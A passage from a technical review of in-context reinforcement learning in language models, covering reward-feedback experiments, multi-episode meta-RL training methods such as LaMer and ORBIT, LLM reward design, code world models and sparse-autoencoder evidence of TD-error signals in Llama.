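Both methods made 50 attempts at each puzzle, so the number of attempts cannot explain the gap between 49% and 90%. But independent attempts may repeat the same failed approach. If every attempt at every puzzle had a 6% chance of success, 50 attempts would solve about 95% of the puzzles, so some puzzles must have been much harder for the model than others. An instruction to try something different could help with the harder puzzles even without rewards.

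Song and colleagues tested this by leaving out the rewards and asking for a different answer each time, which worked significantly less well than the full method. This is useful evidence, but the comparison also changed the instructions, since the full method asked for improved versions of earlier answers too. Another control kept the instructions and set every reward to zero. In the Game of 24, a reward of zero means that a step has made it impossible to reach 24, so this control gave the model false information about its good steps. Shuffling the rewards would have been a cleaner test.

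The method also did well in creative writing, where an automatic judge preferred its results to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to the best of 50 independent attempts 94% of the time. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, its average best score was 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine. The researchers report that their method also beat Self-Refine and Reflexion in every setting with other models, but their results include exceptions. With Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, for example, Self-Refine solved 83% of the problems from the AIME mathematics competition and their method solved 80%.

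One test used 30 papers published after the model's training data ended. The model saw only each paper's title and had to write its abstract. The reward was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. After 200 rounds the model scored 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. Because the model could not have memorised these abstracts, the researchers conclude that it learned from the reward.

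That may well be right, but recall does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts with more technical terms tend to score higher. The model may have learned that from the rewards, or its abstracts may have grown as the prompt filled with earlier versions. The researchers did not repeat this test with false rewards, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

### The same attempts with false rewards

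Kwon and colleagues ran the most complete set of controls. In their first experiment, Qwen3.5-9B attempted programming problems 50 times and ScienceWorld tasks ten times, with up to ten earlier attempts in each prompt. The rewards were true, flipped, random or missing. In all four conditions, the model performed better than it did without a history. Random and missing rewards worked about as well as true ones, and flipped rewards were only slightly worse on the programming problems.

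The next experiment kept the attempts fixed and changed only the rewards. Six models each worked on 60 programming problems, with five earlier attempts in the prompt. True rewards led to better results than no history in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, but they also beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those.

This count probably understates the effect of the rewards. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still produce the best score in at least a third of the 147 combinations, or about 49. Ties must have been common, perhaps because several versions passed all the tests. The researchers counted a tie as evidence that the reward did not matter.

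A more sensitive experiment measured how often Qwen3.5-9B repeated an attempt from its prompt, tracking the best and the worst of ten earlier attempts at each problem. The model generated 500 new answers in each condition.

| Prompt | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
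| This attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The rewards clearly affected the model's output, since a true high score made it more likely to repeat the best attempt and a false low score made it less likely. But the model produced the worst attempt far more often when the prompt included that attempt with a low score than when the prompt left it out. This fits the finding by Monea and colleagues that mistakes in the prompt hurt performance.

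An attempt's position in the prompt mattered more than its reward. Moving the best attempt to the end raised its repeat rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. Instructing the model not to imitate repeated failures had almost no effect.

Kwon and colleagues estimated that the reward had about 14% as much effect as showing the attempt. They measured both effects by the change in the average log-probability per token of the worst attempt. Showing the attempt raised this average by 0.416, and adding a false high reward raised it by another 0.058. Comparing the true and false rewards gives a larger estimate. The total increase was 0.360 with the true reward and 0.474 with the false one, and the difference of 0.114 is 27% of 0.416. By either measure, the reward had less effect than the attempt, but its effect was not negligible.

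The researchers conclude that this form of in-context reinforcement learning is ordinary in-context learning, in which the examples matter more than their labels. They found that programs with their lines out of order were about as useful in the prompt as intact ones. Attempts at a different problem were much less useful for programming, but on ScienceWorld they worked about as well as the model's own history (−43.0 against −42.2). The evidence that examples must come from the same task is therefore mixed.

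Their results seem to conflict with those of Monea and colleagues, who found almost no learning without rewards. The tasks may explain much of the difference. A model that reads an old program can often judge whether the code is sensible, and the ScienceWorld history describes what happened after each action, so the reward adds little information. In a classification task with meaningless labels, the model can find out whether a guess was right only from the reward.

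Model size may also matter, and the Kwon experiments did not include very large models. The programming prompt described the earlier scores and asked for code, but did not ask the model to beat those scores. The researchers report that instructions to explore or to reason about the rewards made little difference. GPT-5-mini's perfect results with five buttons show that a model can use rewards accurately when the task is to compare them, but it may not do so when writing a program.

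### Writing a policy from a reward function

Most of these tasks involve one answer or choice at a time. Controlling an agent over many steps is harder. In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (2023), Brooks and colleagues used language models for in-context policy iteration, a version of a classical method that alternates between estimating how good each action is and changing the policy to favour the best ones. Despite the paper's optimistic title, Monea and colleagues list this among early experiments in which models did not learn in general.

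Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, present PromptPO, a system that has the model write a whole policy as code instead of choosing each action. This is nearly the reverse of Eureka, since the model receives the reward function and writes the policy.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro reads Python code for the reward function and a description of the states and actions. The prompt omits the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine what each action does. The model writes ten candidate policies, and a program runs them and selects the one with the highest average return. The model then comments on that policy's results and writes ten more policies. Its prompt also includes the best policy from each earlier round.

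PromptPO matched or beat the best of several standard reinforcement learning algorithms in 15 of 19 environments, and it needed less than a tenth as many steps in 11. It did well at moving a robot's hand but poorly on most tasks that required setting a force for each joint. The standard algorithms started from scratch, while Gemini had already been trained on data that, the researchers acknowledge, probably included many of the environments. The model reproduced one maze layout from public documentation, so the researchers designed a new maze.

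To reduce this problem, they also created random grid worlds called NoiseWorld. The agent has to reach a goal on a board whose squares carry code numbers that the prompt does not explain. Some squares are walls, some may send the agent back to the start, and some end the episode with a large penalty.

PromptPO matched the standard algorithms here with far fewer steps, but it found its best policy in the first round, before it received any feedback. The model had written programs that estimated the effects of the squares from experience and then planned a route, so the learning took place inside these programs while they ran. This is impressive evidence that the model can choose a suitable learning algorithm, but it does not show that the model learned from rewards in its prompt.

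Both PromptPO and the standard algorithms failed on two boards where the agent had to visit two special squares in the right order before the goal gave a reward. When the researchers explained this requirement in the prompt for one of these boards, PromptPO solved it. As in the key-and-door room, success depended on knowing about an intermediate step that was not evident from the final reward.

Feedback may have helped more in other environments. In the new maze and some of the robot-arm tasks, the best policies came after one or more rounds of feedback. But each round also added ten new candidates, and the researchers did not compare the results with those from the same number of candidates written without feedback.

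### Reward design as in-context reinforcement learning

Iterative reward design can be described in the same terms. The designer model's action is a complete reward function R, and the reward for that action is the fitness F of the policy trained on it. After k attempts, the model writes its next reward function based on

task description, (R₁, F₁), (R₂, F₂), …, (R_k, F_k)

This resembles the button problem with an enormous number of buttons, where each press requires a full training run. The results are also noisy, so a search that discards a good reward function after one unlucky run makes the same mistake as the greedy learner. Training a second policy on each reward function would reduce this risk but use up part of the budget. Karim and Keon studied this tradeoff.

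In the button tests, the language model decides which option to press next. Most reward design systems leave much of the selection to ordinary code, and the parallel fails where they do.

| System | What the model writes | How the system chooses the past attempts to build on |
|---|---|---|
| Button tests | A choice of button | The model decides, using the history or averages |
| Classification, best methods | A category | A program deletes the mistakes |
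| PromptPO | A policy | A program keeps the best of each round |
| Eureka | A reward function | A program keeps only the latest winner |
| RF-Agent | A reward function | A program favours high scores and seldom-visited branches |

RF-Agent's bonus for seldom-visited branches has the same form as UCB's bonus for seldom-tried buttons, so much of the exploration happens in the program.

Eureka's feedback summarizes each reward component. This works more like an error message, so using it well is closer to debugging than to learning from a simple reward. BIRD found no measurable benefit from feedback when there were many drafts.

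The controls for in-context learning would work here too. ICPL shows the designer model the best and the worst of six reward functions. An experimenter could swap the "best" and "worst" labels, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and train policies on all the reward functions the model writes next, not just the best. If the average fitness of these policies fell, the designer model must have been using the labels. Scores can't be shuffled in Eureka, because its prompt contains only one reward function.

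## Training language models to learn from reward

Predicting text gives a language model little direct practice at using rewards in its prompt, so weak results from prompting alone are not very surprising. Researchers can train this skill by giving a model several attempts at the same task and rewarding it for the combined result. The idea dates from 2016, when researchers used it to train small recurrent networks. Since late 2025, several groups have applied it to language models.

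### Why a second attempt changes the first

Suppose a room has an open exit worth 0.6 and two closed doors. One door leads to a prize worth 1 and the other to an empty cupboard. The prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and it stays there if the agent gets a second attempt.

| Strategy | First attempt | Second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the open exit both times | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
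| Try a door, then go to the prize | 0.5 on average | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent trained on single episodes learns to take the exit, because the exit gives a reward of 0.6 and a door gives 0.5 on average. An agent trained on the total reward of two episodes learns to try a door, which gives 0.1 less than the exit on average in the first episode but 0.4 more in the second.

The general objective for N episodes of one task is

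J = E[ G⁽¹⁾ + βG⁽²⁾ + β²G⁽³⁾ + … + βᴺ⁻¹G⁽ᴺ⁾ ]

where G⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return of the nth episode and β, between 0 and 1, discounts later episodes. The average E covers many different tasks. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary single-episode objective. In the example, trying a door is the better strategy whenever β is above 0.25.

The objective contains no bonus for exploring. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the need to explore is implicit, since an agent that learns about a task quickly earns more reward in later episodes. This incentive exists only if the agent can remember the first episode during the second and the tasks differ. If the prize were always behind the left door, training would store that fact in the agent's weights and the agent would never need to look.

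### Networks that learn with fixed weights

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on this kind of objective. At each step the network received the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal showing whether the episode had ended. Its hidden state carried over between episodes of the same task and was reset for each new task.

In one experiment, a network explored small mazes using camera images, with two episodes in each maze to find a target. On 1,000 new mazes, its successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it evidently retained some information about the target's location. It sometimes lost that information and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

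The researchers also used the button problem, with payout rates chosen at random. With ten buttons and 100 presses, the network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.4 for UCB and 82.8 for the Gittins index, which closely approximates the best possible strategy. With 50 buttons and 500 presses, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same network closed this gap when trained to imitate the Gittins choices, so it was capable of a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

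Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) independently developed the same approach in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They trained a network on 20,000 two-button problems. With its weights frozen, the network did better on new problems than UCB and Thompson sampling, though not as well as the Gittins index. As a control, the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, and its performance fell to chance, which is clear evidence that it learned from reward.

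A learned method can also use regularities in its training tasks. If one button's payout rate is always 1 minus the other's, every press gives information about both buttons. UCB and Thompson sampling don't use this link unless someone adapts them, but a network trained on such problems can learn to use it.

### Imitating agents as they learn

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, replaced the multi-episode objective with imitation. They first trained many separate agents, each on its own task, and saved everything the agents did during training, including their early failures. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each agent's next action from its history. The training loss was

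−Σ log P( action | earlier observations, actions and rewards; current observation )

The history has to span several episodes to show the agent improving. The transformer can then predict the next action accurately only by predicting further improvement. In a new task, it builds up a history of its own attempts and improves on them by predicting in the same way, with its weights fixed.

One test environment was a harder version of the key-and-door room. The key and the door were invisible, and each could be on any of 81 squares, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. An agent knew only its own position, so it could discover the layout only through reward. It received a reward of 1 for finding the key and another for then reaching the door.

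For comparison, the researchers trained a second transformer on the behaviour of agents that had already mastered their tasks. This transformer did poorly on a ten-button problem. Experts rarely need to search, so their histories contain few examples of recovering from a wrong choice. The transformer trained on learning histories did well, and it did better than the RL² network when the good buttons changed from mostly odd-numbered, as in training, to mostly even-numbered. It also needed less experience to learn than the algorithms it had imitated.

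Neither transformer was a language model. The successful one could learn in context because people had filled its training data with examples of learning, so its success doesn't suggest that training on ordinary text would produce the same ability. Imitation also copies whatever exploration the original agents did, while the multi-episode objective favours exploration only when it increases total reward across episodes.

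### Attempts linked by written reflection

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) applied the multi-episode objective to a language model. Its method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, and its next prompt contains the failed attempt and the reflection. LaMer uses the result of the next attempt to train the reflection too, so the model learns to write reflections that help.

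A success ends the series of attempts. With β = 0.6, it earns a reward of 10 on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck in corners. In MineSweeper the player uncovers safe squares on a board with hidden mines. In Webshop the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. The table compares LaMer with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which used the same number of training attempts as LaMer.

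| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first attempt | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary training, within three attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, with memory of earlier attempts | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer outperformed the ordinarily trained model by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11% for Sokoban and swaps the other two figures.) Part of this advantage comes from having a memory. When the researchers also gave the ordinarily trained model its earlier attempts and reflections, the gap fell to 8 points on Sokoban and 14 on MineSweeper, though it was 15 on Webshop.

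LaMer's first attempts were worse than those of the ordinarily trained model on MineSweeper and Webshop, so ordinary training is the better choice for someone who needs the task done in one try. Jiang and colleagues interpret the weaker start as exploration, and the LaMer-trained model did try a wider variety of moves. It may also have started worse partly because it had less practice at first attempts. For each task, ordinary training used 24 first attempts, while LaMer used eight series of up to three attempts, which included only eight first attempts.

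On Sokoban, removing the reflections from the prompt and keeping only the earlier attempts lowered success to 34.8%, below the result for ordinary training. Reflections alone worked better than reflections and attempts together on all three tasks, raising success on MineSweeper from 74.4% to 80.5%. The attempts may cause the same problem that Kwon and colleagues found in untrained models, which were more likely to repeat a failed program when it was in the prompt.

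LaMer also did better than ordinary training on some unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained models on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded at 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and at 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. Training with LaMer took about twice as long, because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

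Other groups have reported gains from similar training. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models that search for information and write reflections between episodes. They report relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3% across eight benchmarks. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games between several agents and reports that its models adapted to opponents they had not faced in training.

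### Games the model had not practised

A model that is trained on MineSweeper and then improves over three games of it may have learned a routine specific to that game. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models on games that were not used in training.

The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed but hidden habits. The test games were Maze, in which the player sees only the neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, in which the player must find a hidden three-digit code. Each task lasted three episodes, and the reward was the number of episodes in which the model succeeded. In this method, called ORBIT, the model keeps the record of earlier episodes in its prompt and has no separate reflection step.

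In Mastermind the code is three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible codes. Three guesses per episode are often too few to find the right one. But the code stays the same across episodes, so a player who remembers the feedback has up to nine guesses in total.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. The table shows success in the third episode.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
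|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Single-episode reinforcement learning on the same games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The Mastermind result is striking because ordinary training on the same games made the model slightly worse. But Mastermind is similar to Wordle, since in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets feedback on correct symbols and positions. Maze is less like any of the training games, and ORBIT's lead over ordinary training there was only 10 points. With 256 test mazes, the 95% interval for that lead is roughly 1 to 19 points if the results are independent, not counting variation between training runs.

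Lin and colleagues also counted how many new states the model visited in the second episode after failing in the first. The average was 1.64 for the original model, 4.11 after ordinary training and 4.69 after ORBIT. Most of the increase in exploration therefore came with ordinary training. ORBIT may have contributed more by teaching the model to use what it had found.

The researchers trained versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did better, mainly in later episodes, and the largest matched GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model from OpenAI, on the average score across the two test games. However, to compare sizes, the researchers used the saved copy of each model that did best on the test games in the third episode, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The largest model's score in the GPT-5.2 comparison is probably too high for the same reason, because that model appears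 only in the experiments on size.

### What the theory of chain of thought proves

These experiments measure behaviour, and many internal processes could make a model improve between episodes. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how one such process could work. In ordinary chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The theory treats each step as one update of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

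The algorithm is temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. It describes a state s by a list of numbers x(s) and estimates the state's value as v(s) = x(s) · w, where w is a list of adjustable weights. After a reward R and a move to state s′, it changes the weights by

α · ( R + γv(s′) − v(s) ) · x(s)

where α sets the size of the change. The part in brackets is positive if the step went better than the old estimate predicted.

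Suppose a model has seen an agent receive no reward for opening a door and then a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let each update replace an estimate with its target.

| Updates | Value before opening the door | Value once the door is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each update spreads the value back by one state, so a longer chain of reasoning can connect a reward to earlier events without new experience.

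Xie and colleagues prove three results about a very small transformer:

- With suitable parameters, each generated step performs exactly one such update, averaged over all the experience in the prompt.
- The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor. The floor depends on how much experience the prompt contains, so further reasoning cannot make up for too little data.
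- As the number of steps grows without limit, the same parameters minimise a particular training loss.

The transformer has a single layer and uses linear attention, which omits a standard step in how language models weigh parts of their input. Its prompt is a grid of numbers, and each "thought" is a new list of weights instead of a sentence. The transformer only evaluates a given policy, so it doesn't have to choose actions or whether to explore. The proof about training fixes most of the parameters in advance, and it shows that a minimum exists but not that training will find it.

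In a small experiment, the researchers left all the parameters free and trained the transformer on 5,000 randomly generated problems. The learned parameters, averaged over ten runs, closely resembled the predicted pattern, so training can produce this algorithm in a tiny model built for the purpose. A large language model has many layers, works with words and learned mostly from text, so it might improve from rewards in a different way. The theory establishes that a transformer can carry out reinforcement learning as it generates output, but whether any large model does so has to be tested separately.

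### What trained models reveal about prompted ones

The gains from training suggest that the ability was weak or unused beforehand. Before training, written reflections made little difference to Qwen3-4B's performance. It solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts with reflections and 12.9% without them. On MineSweeper, it solved 9.8% with reflections and 8.6% without. The model was bad at both games, though, so it may have understood its mistakes but lacked the skill to avoid them.

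ORBIT's training was short, at 100 updates with 64 series of episodes each. This brief practice on five simple games helped the model with two others, which suggests that it already had many of the necessary skills, such as drawing conclusions from clues, and that training mainly taught it to apply them across episodes. The prompt had told the model to use information from earlier episodes, but this instruction was evidently not enough without training.

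A trained model's success is therefore poor evidence that its untrained version was already learning from reward. The largest models may need less of this training, since GPT-5.2 with prompting alone did as well as the trained 14-billion-parameter model. But GPT-5.2's post-training may have included similar tasks.

It is also unclear how much these language models learn from reward itself. In LaMer, the model gets another attempt only after failing, so every earlier attempt in the prompt has the same result. The model instead learns from details of the task, such as where it hit a mine. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues repeated their tests with missing or false rewards, as Wang and colleagues had done with missing rewards in 2016. Reward clearly shaped the models during training, but at test time they may have relied mostly on their other observations.

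### Training a model to design rewards

No published study appears to have tested whether multi-episode training makes a language model better at writing reward functions. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the RDA method from the BIRD comparison. Its cycle of summarising failures and revising the reward code looks a lot like LaMer's, but the model is not trained to write more useful summaries. The closest work is probably the RSI-Dojo project on post-training, but it used supervised learning and did not measure the quality of the agent's rewards.

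One likely reason for the gap is the compute required. Gao and colleagues name the repeated training of sub-agents as the main limitation of RF-Agent and similar methods. ORBIT's training involved up to 100 × 64 × 3 = 19,200 attempts. If each attempt were a reward function, that would equal 240 runs of Eureka, each of which took up to a day on eight GPUs. This would be expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it, and small grid worlds would be much cheaper.

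In such an experiment, the designer model would write one reward function per episode, and its own reward would be the fitness of the resulting policy. Researchers could then test the model in environments with new rules and compare its second drafts with fresh first drafts, using both true and shuffled fitness scores. They would need a sound measure of fitness, because a designer model trained on the humanoid benchmark's faulty score could learn to write rewards that make robots flail, and could do the same on new tasks.

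## What reward-writing and internal signals show about representation

A designer model that writes a good reward for the key-and-door room can evidently describe progress there, but it may not be able to make progress itself. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities by using language models to choose actions in some experiments and to supply rewards for a separate agent in others.

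### Acting and judging

The experiments covered four environments: difficult tasks on simulated web pages (MiniWob-Hard), Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

To test how well a language model chooses actions, the researchers had GPT-4o choose every action. Its prompt included worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, then criticise and revise its plan. To test how well models produce rewards, they used smaller open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images, and trained a separate agent only on the resulting reward.

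The most reliable way to get a reward did not involve code. The model looked at two observations from the environment and said which showed more progress towards the goal. From many such comparisons, the researchers fitted a reward r that satisfies

P(first preferred to second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If r is 2 when the agent holds the key and 1 when it does not, the formula predicts that the model will prefer the situation with the key 73% of the time.

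Agents trained on these preference-based rewards did well in all four environments. GPT-4o, acting directly, matched them only on the web tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Gemini Pro did about as well as GPT-4o. Showing GPT-4o the preference-based reward in its prompt made no significant difference.

The comparison is uneven, because the sub-agents practised in the environment and GPT-4o did not. In one test, the researchers also trained a language model to act by fine-tuning it on expert examples. After a million samples, it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent trained on preference-based rewards, but training the language model used about 350 times as much computation. The main result is therefore that these models were better at judging progress than at acting without practice.

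Rewards written as code depended much more on what people put in the prompt. The table shows performance on Meta-World.

| Designer model | What the code could read | Extra help in the prompt | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Images | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| GPT-4o | The robot's state | None | 5% |
| GPT-4o | The robot's state | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
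| Llama 3 70B | The robot's state | None | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | The robot's state | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |

PaliGemma's preferences led to 72% without either form of help. The increase from 5% to 76% supports the pipeline interpretation because people supplied the missing knowledge. But Llama gained little from similar help, so the designer model's ability mattered too.

### Recognising progress without predicting it

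Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the models chose poor actions because they did not understand the environments' dynamics well. To test this, they showed a model the current observation and an action, and asked it to tell the real next observation from a random one. They also asked it which of two actions had led from one observation to the next. The model did relatively poorly on both tests. When it had to produce the next observation itself, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack.

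These last figures probably understate the model's knowledge. The colours that follow a guess in Wordle depend on a hidden word, so even an expert can't predict them reliably. NetHack involves chance and unseen parts of the map. The researchers also acknowledge that weak knowledge of the dynamics doesn't fully explain the Wordle results.

The judgements of progress were much better. In the eight-by-eight key-and-door room, the preference-based reward marked picking up the key and opening the door as important steps, and an agent trained on it learned much faster than one trained on the sparse reward. For Wordle, the researchers programmed a near-optimal player and estimated the value of its positions. The preference-based reward correlated almost perfectly with those estimates.

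Judging is easier than acting because it only requires comparing situations that have already occurred, without predicting which action would lead from one to the other. The sub-agent learns those dynamics, which the language model doesn't know, by practicing in the environment.

A model that is better at specifying success than at achieving it may therefore know the order of a few milestones but little about how actions work. This limits what a working reward function can show about the model's knowledge of the environment. In the key-and-door room, the milestones follow from common knowledge about keys and doors.

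The researchers also created Eldrow, a version of Wordle in which the colours have different meanings. The model's preferences correlated very poorly with the optimal values in this game, which suggests that it was still applying the familiar rules. The correlation recovered after the researchers added hints about the new rules to the prompt. The model could evidently use unfamiliar rules once told about them, though this experiment tested its preferences and not reward code.

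The gap between judging and acting may also be smaller for newer models, or for models that can act by writing programs. With PromptPO, Gemini 3 Pro wrote whole policies as code and matched standard learning algorithms in most environments.

### Writing the environment as code

A more direct test of whether a model knows the rules is to ask it to write them down. A code world model is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. For the key-and-door room, an illustrative program might contain this rule:

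```python
if action == "toggle" and state.facing_door and state.has_key:
    state.door_open = True
```

Planning software can run such a program to try out sequences of actions before the agent moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WorldCoder, in which a language model writes Python code for the state, the actions, the transitions and the reward. Planning with this code requires no further calls to the language model. According to *Code World Model* (2026), WorldCoder also refines its program by interacting with the environment.

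Dainese and colleagues developed a different search in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024). The language model edits a class called "Environment", and the search selects the versions that best explain recorded transitions, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). The survey also warns that repeatedly writing, revising and running simulators can take a lot of computation. Lehrach and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model turn a game's written rules into a simulator.

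Researchers can check transition code more directly than reward code, because each prediction is either right or wrong. But high accuracy does not guarantee a useful program. Suppose an agent moves at random for 10,000 steps and opens the door only five times. A program with no rule for opening doors could still predict 99.95% of the steps correctly, but a planner using it would find no route to a goal behind the door. Conversely, a program that got the colour of one irrelevant tile wrong on every step would have zero accuracy if the whole state had to match, yet it could support perfect plans. A fair evaluation therefore needs to measure planning as well as prediction.

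An evaluation also has to separate the model's knowledge from the corrections it receives. When a search selects programs that fit recorded transitions, much of the information in the final version comes from the environment. When people supply the rules of a game, the model mainly translates them into code. The accuracy of a first draft, written before the model sees any transitions or complete rules, would be better evidence of what the model already knew.

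Even a perfect program would not show that the network contains a similar model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the approach as moving the world model out of the language model's forward pass, the computation that produces each token, and into code that people can inspect and test. A programmer can write a correct simulator one rule at a time without being able to simulate the game mentally. *Code World Model* also describes a FAIR CodeGen Team project that trained a language model on records of running Python programs so that the network itself would learn to simulate them.

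### The temporal-difference error

Studies of a model's internal activity need a specific quantity to look for. One candidate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, the gap between outcome and expectation that drives temporal-difference learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The following examples use γ = 0.99 and made-up estimates for the key-and-door room.

| Step | r | V(s) | V(s′) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
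| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.195 |
| Drop the key | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.203 |
| Move towards the door as expected | 0 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reach the goal slightly early | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |

Replacing V with the best achievable values, V*, makes the right-hand side equal to the ideal shaped reward in the argument from a working reward to knowledge. A network that computed this quantity for the sub-agent's task would have the numbers that an excellent reward function should return. TD errors are therefore an obvious thing to look for inside a designer model, but finding them during some other task would not show that the model computes them for the sub-agent's task.

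### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, processes text in 80 successive blocks. After each block, it represents every token as a list of 8,192 numbers. A single number often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time is not very informative.

A probe avoids this problem by using the whole list, but the researcher has to choose which quantity to look for in advance and supply the correct answers during training.

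A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns without such answers. It rewrites the list h as a combination of features, only a few of which should be active at once, and then tries to reconstruct the list from them. Training minimises

(size of h − ĥ)² + β × (penalty for active features)

where ĥ is the reconstruction and β sets the strength of the penalty. A researcher can then check whether any feature tracks a quantity such as the TD error. With many features in each of 80 blocks, the best match may look impressive partly by chance, which makes it all the more important to intervene on the feature as well.

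### Prediction errors in Llama

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Llama as it learned simple tasks from rewards in its prompt. In the first task, Llama chose left or right and saw either an apple or an orange, always with a reward of zero. It then chose left or right again and received points. To do well, it had to connect the final points to its first choice.

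The experiment consisted of 100 runs of 30 episodes each. In each run, a program picked random actions for the first seven episodes, and Llama chose the actions after that. The 70-billion-parameter model did clearly better than chance and often found the best policy, while an 8-billion-parameter version stayed around chance.

They then fitted simple learning rules to Llama's choices. Q-learning, which uses TD errors to learn the value of each action, fitted best, with a score of 2,729 (lower is better). A rule that considered only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a rule that repeated past actions scored 5,745. Even the Q-learning fit was loose. If the score covers the 4,600 choices Llama made itself, Q-learning typically gave the chosen action a probability of about 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

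In block 34, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model, so it accounted for about a third of their variance. The feature also jumped when the rewards or the effects of the actions changed unexpectedly. Setting it to zero made Llama earn less and behave less like a Q-learner. Setting the feature in the same block that was least related to TD errors to zero did not make Llama behave less like a Q-learner. This contrast is good evidence that Llama used the first feature, although a control feature with a similar overall level of activity would have been a stricter comparison.

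In a second task, Llama read the history of a Q-learning agent in a five-by-five grid and predicted its next action. Its predictions were better with true rewards than with random ones, even though the action sequences were identical. Many studies of in-context reinforcement learning lack this kind of control, though here Llama was predicting another agent's actions, not choosing its own. Four of Llama's features correlated with the agent's TD errors at 0.75 or higher. Switching them off made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off control features made little difference.

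In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points and predicted the next point. TD learning can also estimate which points are likely to come up later, and Llama again had features that tracked the errors in such estimates. The best correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for simple surprise at the next point. Switching off one feature lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

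The results from this task make it less likely that the features are specifically about goals. The features may be part of a more general method of prediction that Llama also applies to rewards. Demircan and colleagues add that they trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task, did not test other language models, and do not know which circuits compute the errors. But the interventions support a fairly strong conclusion, that a model trained to predict text can carry signals similar to TD errors and use them when it learns from a prompt.

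### Value and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for related signals in models solving problems. Here a "neuron" is one of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a token, and "value" is the chance that the model's answer will be correct.

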